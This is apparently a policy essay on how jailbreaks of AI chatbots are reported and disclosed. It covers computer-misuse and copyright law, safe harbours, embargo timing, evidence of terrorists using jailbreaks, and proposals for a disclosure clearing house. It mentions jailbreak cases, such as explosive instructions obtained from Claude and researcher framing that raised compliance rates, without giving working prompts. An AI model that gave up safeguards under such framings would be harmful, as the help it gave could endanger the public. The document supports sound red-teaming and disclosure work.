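When a jailbreak works on the underlying model, the developer needs the report too, because a railway can tighten its own filter but cannot retrain someone else's model or protect the developer's other customers. Some organisations already divide reports this way. The European Commission's vulnerability disclosure policy, for example, excludes flaws in vendors' systems and tells finders to report them to the vendor. Someone testing a chatbot from outside often cannot tell whose part has failed, and may need permission from both companies.

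### Computer-misuse law in the UK

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* aims to protect computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to access a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. Asking a public chatbot about train times is clearly authorised, but extracting a hidden system prompt or altering messages to get past a filter may not be, because the company did not invite the public to use the chatbot that way. The offence has no exception for good motives.

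Eurostar's *Responsible Disclosure* policy gave Donald little protection. In the February 2025 version, Eurostar asked finders for logs and screenshots, which suggests it expected people to look for flaws. But it did not expressly authorise testing or rule out legal action, and it reserved the right to "deal appropriately with attack and extortion attempts". It also told finders to keep everything they learned about its systems confidential, with no end date. Read literally, this would have forbidden the December publication even if Eurostar had fixed every flaw. None of the accounts mentions Eurostar trying to enforce the clause. By March 2026, the policy page sent finders to Eurostar's new reporting portal, but the clauses on extortion and confidentiality were unchanged.

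Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed amendments that would give legitimate researchers a legal defence. Holmes argues in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* that without one, they "risk legal action simply for responsibly reporting vulnerabilities". The Computer Misuse Act punishes the access rather than the report, but a useful report explains exactly what the finder did and could serve as evidence against them.

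The CyberUp Campaign, which represents supporters of reform, has drafted a defence with four tests. The benefits of the work must outweigh its likely harm, and the researcher must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, act with honest intent and be competent. The campaign points to Portugal, which changed its law in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Portuguese law protects people who act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful methods and delete any data within 10 days of a fix. Mindgard waited 69 days to report its findings about Claude to Anthropic, so it would probably have failed the condition on immediate reporting.

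The UK government announced in the 2026 King's Speech that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill, as Computer Weekly reported in *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The announcement did not change the law. A new defence would help people who test chatbots for bomb-making advice or violent pictures only if it covered more than traditional hacking.

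### Computer-misuse and copyright law in the US

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also depends on whether access was authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. Using information they are allowed to obtain for an improper purpose is not enough. This makes it harder to treat a breach of a chatbot's terms of service as a crime. But the court did not decide whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can, and a company could argue that a safety classifier is a technical barrier.

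Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. CyberUp counts the US among the countries that protect researchers, but this policy protects them less than a statute would. The department can withdraw it, companies can still sue, and states can still prosecute under their own laws. The policy also doesn't treat research as good faith if its purpose is to extort the owners of the systems being tested. Even a careless remark about blackmail can therefore harm a researcher, because it calls into question the motive on which the protection depends.

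Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company could argue that a chatbot's safeguards are such measures. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let them test generative AI for bias and harmful output, but in October 2024 the Office recommended against it. It found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, and that an exemption would not solve them.

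The decision did not make jailbreaking a breach of copyright. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on someone else's computer with the owner's permission. The exemption could help someone who tests an open-weight model at home, but it does not cover someone who tests a hosted chatbot without permission. The Office reconsiders exemptions every three years, so its next decision is due in 2027.

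### Account bans, illegal output and police visits

As the Copyright Office noted, a company can stop a tester without going to court. Most chatbot developers' terms of service forbid bypassing safeguards, and a company that detects an attempt can close the account, as may have happened to Zwaan on ChatGPT. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films, as he and Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

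Some output can be illegal to possess, whatever the tester's purpose. Making or keeping sexual images of children is generally a crime in the UK and the US, and UK law expressly covers realistic computer-generated ones. A tester who checks whether an image model will produce such images may commit an offence if it does. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting approved organisations carry out these tests, but the proposal would not help an independent researcher without approval.

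Weapons advice carries a different legal risk in the UK, where the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Act now lists journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. A commercial firm such as Mindgard, which obtained instructions for an explosive from Claude, would have to show that security testing is one too. It probably could, but a hobbyist who saved the same answer might find it harder to show a reasonable excuse.

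Threats and bans are better documented than prosecutions. Computer Weekly describes a police visit to Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly connected his research with WannaCry, the 2017 global ransomware attack. His case shows that police can mistake a researcher for a criminal, but it did not involve a chatbot. None of the published accounts of the jailbreaks by Mindgard, Cato, Zwaan or Rivasseau mentions a lawsuit or a prosecution.

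That record probably understates the legal pressure, because someone who receives a lawyer's letter may agree to keep quiet, and someone who abandons a test out of fear usually leaves no public trace. The record still suggests that a careful tester who reports a text jailbreak is much more likely to lose an account than to face a criminal charge.

### What a safe harbour can promise

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, AI companies would promise not to sue people who did good-faith research and followed the rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted organisations approve applicants, so that a company would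 not decide alone who may examine its product.

The second promise matters because a company can keep the first and still end the research by closing the researcher's account. It is also harder to keep, because automated monitoring cannot easily distinguish a tester from a criminal when both ask for ransomware, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Advance approval or a special research account would help, but would exclude people like Donald, who found the flaws while using the site as a customer.

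In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not take legal action, and waive terms of service that would forbid the work. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If Eurostar adopted it, a tester would still have no promise from the developer of the model behind the chatbot.

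Even a generous disclosure policy cannot grant immunity from criminal law. The Heritage Fund, a British grant-giving body, states in its policy that it gives nobody permission to break the law. If a third party takes legal action against someone who followed the policy, the fund can make it known that they complied. That could help show good faith, but it would not bind a court. FCDO Services, a UK government agency, offers no indemnity in its policy, *Vulnerability reporting*, for acts that break the law or the policy's rules.

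A company's permission matters more under computer-misuse law, because authorised access is not an offence. It does not protect someone who possesses illegal images, since the company cannot authorise that. Before testing, a finder therefore needs to have the safe harbour in writing and to know which systems and types of output it covers.

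## When to publish and how much to reveal

A tester with legal permission to test a chatbot still has to decide what to publish afterwards. They can publish everything immediately, wait to publish until there is a fix or a deadline passes, announce the result without the method, show the method only to vetted readers, or tell nobody. The best choice depends partly on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks and whether attackers copy published ones, but there is little good evidence on either.

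### Publishing everything at once

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defines full disclosure as immediately publishing all the information about an attack. It also summarises the case for publishing attacks at all, which is that publication helps people find and fix flaws, guides research and shows exactly what a system's protections guarantee. Immediate publication also puts pressure on the developer, who can hardly ignore an attack that anyone can try. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some finders publish to force a quick fix, while others want attention or revenge.

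The main objection to immediate publication is that attackers get the technique before the developer can respond. This is often more serious for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because using a jailbreak doesn't require writing a program.

An early warning about a jailbreak also helps the public less than one about an ordinary software flaw. The owner of a flawed program can switch it off, but giving up a chatbot does not protect people from a bomb that someone else builds with its help. The warning is more useful to a business that has built a product on the model, since it can add a filter or take the product offline.

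Publishing without notice is easier to defend when the technique is already public. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three developers in the ADVERSA test because the successful attacks relied on academic and simulated settings, which were well known and not specific to any company's model. But a developer can know about a family of attacks without knowing that its latest model is vulnerable to one. For example, a persona jailbreak that someone had posted for an earlier version worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sending the developers the four successful conversations would have taken little effort and might have helped them.

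### Waiting for a fix or a deadline

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw to the developer first and publish an account of it later. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this approach mainly for serious cases. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a "security vulnerability" must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, be capable of meaningfully helping malicious people in the near term, and have a specific, feasible fix. The category includes universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses involving biology or offensive hacking. Most other problems with a model's safeguards count as "behavioral flaws", which Transluce handles separately.

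The definition's requirement for a feasible fix is a weak point. An outside tester often cannot tell whether a fix exists, and a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix may be the most dangerous kind to publish. Read strictly, the definition would exclude such a jailbreak from advance notice.

Waiting also leaves people exposed, and a developer can delay publication indefinitely if the finder has promised to wait for a fix. A deadline prevents indefinite delay, but the right length is unclear. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, asks what disclosure window suits a jailbreak that affects everyone who uses a model through its API. One new classifier could protect all of them, so the developer may need less time than a software company.

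Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 suggests that a well-staffed company can block one known technique in a few weeks, though retraining a model could take much longer. The finder and the developer also need to agree early on what counts as a fix, such as reducing the success rate of new variations of the jailbreak below a stated level.

### Publishing the result without the method

Mindgard withheld the details needed to reproduce its Kimi jailbreak, and Rivasseau is withholding his code. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers and had too little research value to justify that risk. The public paper also omits the descriptions of two of the test's goals.

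This approach warns the public and puts pressure on the developer while giving copycats little they can use, but readers have to trust the finder, who may have something to sell. Skilled attackers can also use the knowledge that a jailbreak exists, and which family it belongs to, to narrow their search for it.

A finder can make such a claim easier to judge by reporting the model version, the dates, the number of attempts, the success rate and the graders' qualifications. These details reveal almost nothing about the technique, so secrecy about Mindgard's method cannot explain why the news reports on Kimi lack them.

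### Showing the method to vetted readers

Maple and colleagues argue that conventional vulnerability disclosure does not fit a benchmark like theirs for MLCommons. An ordinary report describes one defect, which the vendor can patch before the details are published. A benchmark publicly compares systems, and a comparison is not a defect that a vendor can patch. Publishing the attack prompts after developers had made changes would also spoil the test for their next models.

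MLCommons therefore decides separately how much to release of each kind of material, and keeps the rest for authorised auditors and researchers.

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, altered prompts and code |
| Results | A grade and resilience gap for each model, and averages across models for each subject and attack category | The full record of prompts, answers and scores for each model |
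| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and decision thresholds |

MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm each item could cause rather than the typical harm. Among other things, it asks whether the harmful content has any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. Because specialised knowledge is a major obstacle to building weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons publishes only averages across models for that subject and expects to continue.

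For child sexual exploitation, however, MLCommons expects to publish results for individual models in future, after child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to abuse. It will publish them only with margins of error, which it cannot yet calculate properly because its automated judge makes too many mistakes.

Deciding who may see the restricted material is difficult. Maple and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the evidence, but so far they report only a review of the attack code by an unnamed member organisation. Because the reviewer is unnamed and Maple's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, an outsider cannot tell how independent the review was. Owiredu-Ashley offers full materials to researchers on request, which leaves one person to decide whom to trust.

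JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to release them. That makes its results easier to reproduce, but it also lets developers train on the attacks.

### Telling nobody

People who find flaws often keep quiet without having weighed whether to disclose them. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes users, journalists and researchers who don't report flaws because they don't know where or how. Broad terms of service can also deter people from looking for flaws, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The terms may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, both of which can be part of legitimate research.

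The case for silence is stronger when a technique is very dangerous, hard to find and impossible to block in downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Everyone who learns of the technique could leak it. That is a strong reason to keep it from the public, but not from the developer, who could train the next model to resist it and warn companies that host the current one.

### How long a secret lasts

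Keeping a jailbreak secret does less good if other people are about to find it too. Software maintainers already face this problem. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that he was tempted to assume any software flaw found with a language model was "trivially discoverable by others", and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. The same reasoning may apply to jailbreaks, since testers also use language models to search for them.

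Suppose that other people rediscover a particular jailbreak at random, once every 90 days on average. The chance that at least one of them has found it after t days is:

1 − e^(−t/90)

Suppose other people find the same jailbreak at a constant rate, taking 90 days on average. The chance that someone else has found it is then 28% after 30 days, 63% after 90 days and 98% after a year. The 90-day average is invented, and nobody knows the real rate. But if rediscovery is roughly this common, a short embargo can protect people while the developer works on a fix, while an NDA with no end date will mostly hide the jailbreak from people who would have used the information well.

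The rate must vary greatly between chatbots. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak is far cheaper to find for Grok 4.5 than for Claude Fable 5, so an embargo would probably delay attackers much less for Grok. It could still be worthwhile, because many people who would paste in a published prompt would not pay for even a cheap search.

### Fixes and copying

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they learn of a jailbreak. They give no figures for how often companies do so, how long it takes or how long the fixes last. Researchers cannot work out these figures from the known cases either, because a developer may fix a jailbreak without announcing it, while finders have a strong incentive to publicise a failure such as OpenAI's partial fix for violent images.

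Google prefers long-term work on jailbreaks to a disclosure programme. That is reasonable, because blocking one prompt after another will not make a model robust. But researchers doing that work need examples to train and test on, and individual reports supply them.

If Google is right that fixes take a long time, a finder who waits for a lasting fix before publishing might wait for years, and one who keeps to a 90-day deadline will often publish while the chatbot is still vulnerable. In that case, withholding the exact method does more to prevent harm than delaying publication by a few weeks.

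There is even less evidence on copying. Some jailbreaks, such as DAN, have clearly spread, but that does not show how many people used them to cause harm. Only developers have the logs needed to study this. They could count attempts that resemble a technique before and after someone publishes it, then compare the change with that for techniques that finders reported privately.

### Evidence of real misuse

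The most detailed account of terrorists using jailbreaks comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of two Boko Haram factions in Nigeria and held 57 interviews in all. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members said foreign jihadists brought laptops to the group's camps and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

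Both factions set up units to question the chatbots and pass the answers up to commanders. When a chatbot refused, members could ask the foreign trainers for help, and when a company blocked an account, they moved to another. Former members said that AI advice had made their explosives more powerful and helped them attack with smaller groups.

These accounts are former fighters' recollections, and the news reports mention no chat logs that could confirm them. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks the group could not have carried out otherwise. Some requests, such as how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, were not obviously harmful.

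The evidence is also somewhat old. Juelich did the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, they covered AI use in 2023 and 2024, and only one former fighter could describe its use as late as 2025. Safeguards may have improved since then.

The findings give some support to both sides of the argument over secrecy. Groups with trainers can share jailbreaks privately, so researchers cannot keep every technique from them by withholding their own. But the trainers could teach anything that researchers publish. Neither HSToday nor eNCA reports where the trainers learned their methods, so it is unclear whether publication contributed.

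Terrorists may not need an elaborate jailbreak to get help from a chatbot. In a pilot test published in July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack that an ordinary web search would not. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The specialists did not count this as jailbreaking, although falsely claiming to be a researcher is a simple form of professional framing.

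The pilot measured what models would provide, not what terrorists had obtained from them. It also included two models whose safety training outsiders had removed, which raised the overall rate of harmful answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, repeats the criticism that many claims in this field rest on worst cases rather than demonstrated use. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. This fits Juelich's interviews, which describe a group improving methods it already used.

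Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the use of jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals, in addition to the state-sponsored hackers that Google's analysts observed. These cases justify treating jailbreaks as a current security problem, but they do not show whether the attackers invented their techniques, bought them or copied them from researchers.

### Limited NDAs and public rubrics

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed four changes that developers could make immediately and an independent clearing house that would take longer to set up.

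One proposal would keep NDAs but limit them to full prompts and harmful answers. After a fix or an agreed period, finders could describe their work in general terms. They could also warn governments and other affected developers without asking permission. This would stop a company from using a contract to hide a slow response, and the company would face little beyond legal work and some embarrassment.

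The limits would need careful drafting. "General terms" could mean the type of technique or enough detail to reproduce it. If a jailbreak works on four chatbots, fixing one should not free the finder to publish while the other three are still vulnerable. Warning a government also carries a risk for the developer, as Anthropic found after Amazon's report on Fable 5.

The next proposal is that developers publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an expert in biology or cybersecurity to judge whether a jailbreak met the standard for high severity. A finder who disagreed with the grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would include those decisions in its published statistics. This would make it harder for a developer to conceal that it often played down serious findings.

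Developers would presumably pay the experts, who might hesitate to rule against a regular client. A detailed rubric for biological weapons could also help an attacker by showing which information matters most. The public version might have to describe the required level of detail and accuracy while the test questions stay private. The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework is a step towards a shared public standard, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

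### Permanent channels and sharing between developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want reporting programmes to run all year and cover many kinds of harm. Short programmes on a single subject leave finders with nowhere to report a jailbreak that falls outside the programme's dates or subject. OpenAI has already made its biological bounty permanent, so the larger gaps are now in other subjects and at other companies.

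Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that bounties could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

A permanent channel needs staff who can reproduce jailbreaks and judge dangerous answers. Paying for reports would attract more good ones, but also more duplicates and screenshots of trivial failures. The largest companies can afford this. Google paid outside researchers $12 million in one year for finding flaws in its software, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. A small developer might need to share a programme with other developers.

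Regular sharing between developers would address a different problem, in which one company blocks a jailbreak and its competitors never hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to exchange examples of jailbreaks and the data they use to train safeguards. They also want the Frontier Model Forum to reveal how much its members use their existing information-sharing agreement. Each company would have to prepare its own data.

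Sharing jailbreaks among chatbot developers has been compared to makers of self-driving cars sharing crash data. But a crash report rarely helps someone cause another crash, while a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker. Developers would have to control access tightly, and a participating developer could exploit what it learned about a rival's weaknesses.

### An independent clearing house

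The clearing house would take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year from finders whose identity it had checked, grade them against a common rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited embargo period to fix the problem. Afterwards, the clearing house would help the finder publish, pay a bounty and release statistics on how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

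This would save finders from contacting six companies separately and prevent any single developer from grading a report about its own model or suppressing it indefinitely. FLARE-AI already sends reports to CERT/CC, but it does not pay bounties or grade jailbreaks against a common standard.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a fairly simple way to route the reports, in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta would receive flaws labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency would receive those labelled as cybersecurity problems. But if a finder had tested only one model, the clearing house would need staff, computing power and permission from developers to test the jailbreak on the others and find out whom to warn.

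Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating developers to fund the bounties. If the developers also paid the staff, the clearing house would depend on the companies it graded, and a company unhappy with its results could threaten to leave. Public money would reduce that dependence but might give the government more influence over what the clearing house published. A compulsory fee from all large developers would be more stable, though it would probably require legislation.

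Spies and criminals would want to steal a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks. The clearing house could limit the damage from a theft by deleting full prompts once they were no longer needed for testing. Identity checks would help keep out people who wanted to learn jailbreaks from the system, but they would also exclude finders who wished to stay anonymous because they feared legal trouble.

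Another risk is that protection would go first to those who pay. Saini's *AI Openness* describes how commercial clearing houses for software flaws already develop fixes under embargo and deliver them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public learns of the flaw. A similar clearing house for jailbreaks could protect the largest developers while a small company hosting an open-weight model remained exposed. The clearing house could avoid this by warning any affected company that agreed to keep the report confidential, including non-members.

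The statistics on repair times would supply evidence now missing from the argument over embargoes. Developers could still report shorter times by blocking only the reported prompt and declaring the problem fixed. To prevent this, the clearing house would have to try new variations of the prompt itself before recording the problem as fixed, and test again after the developer released its next model.
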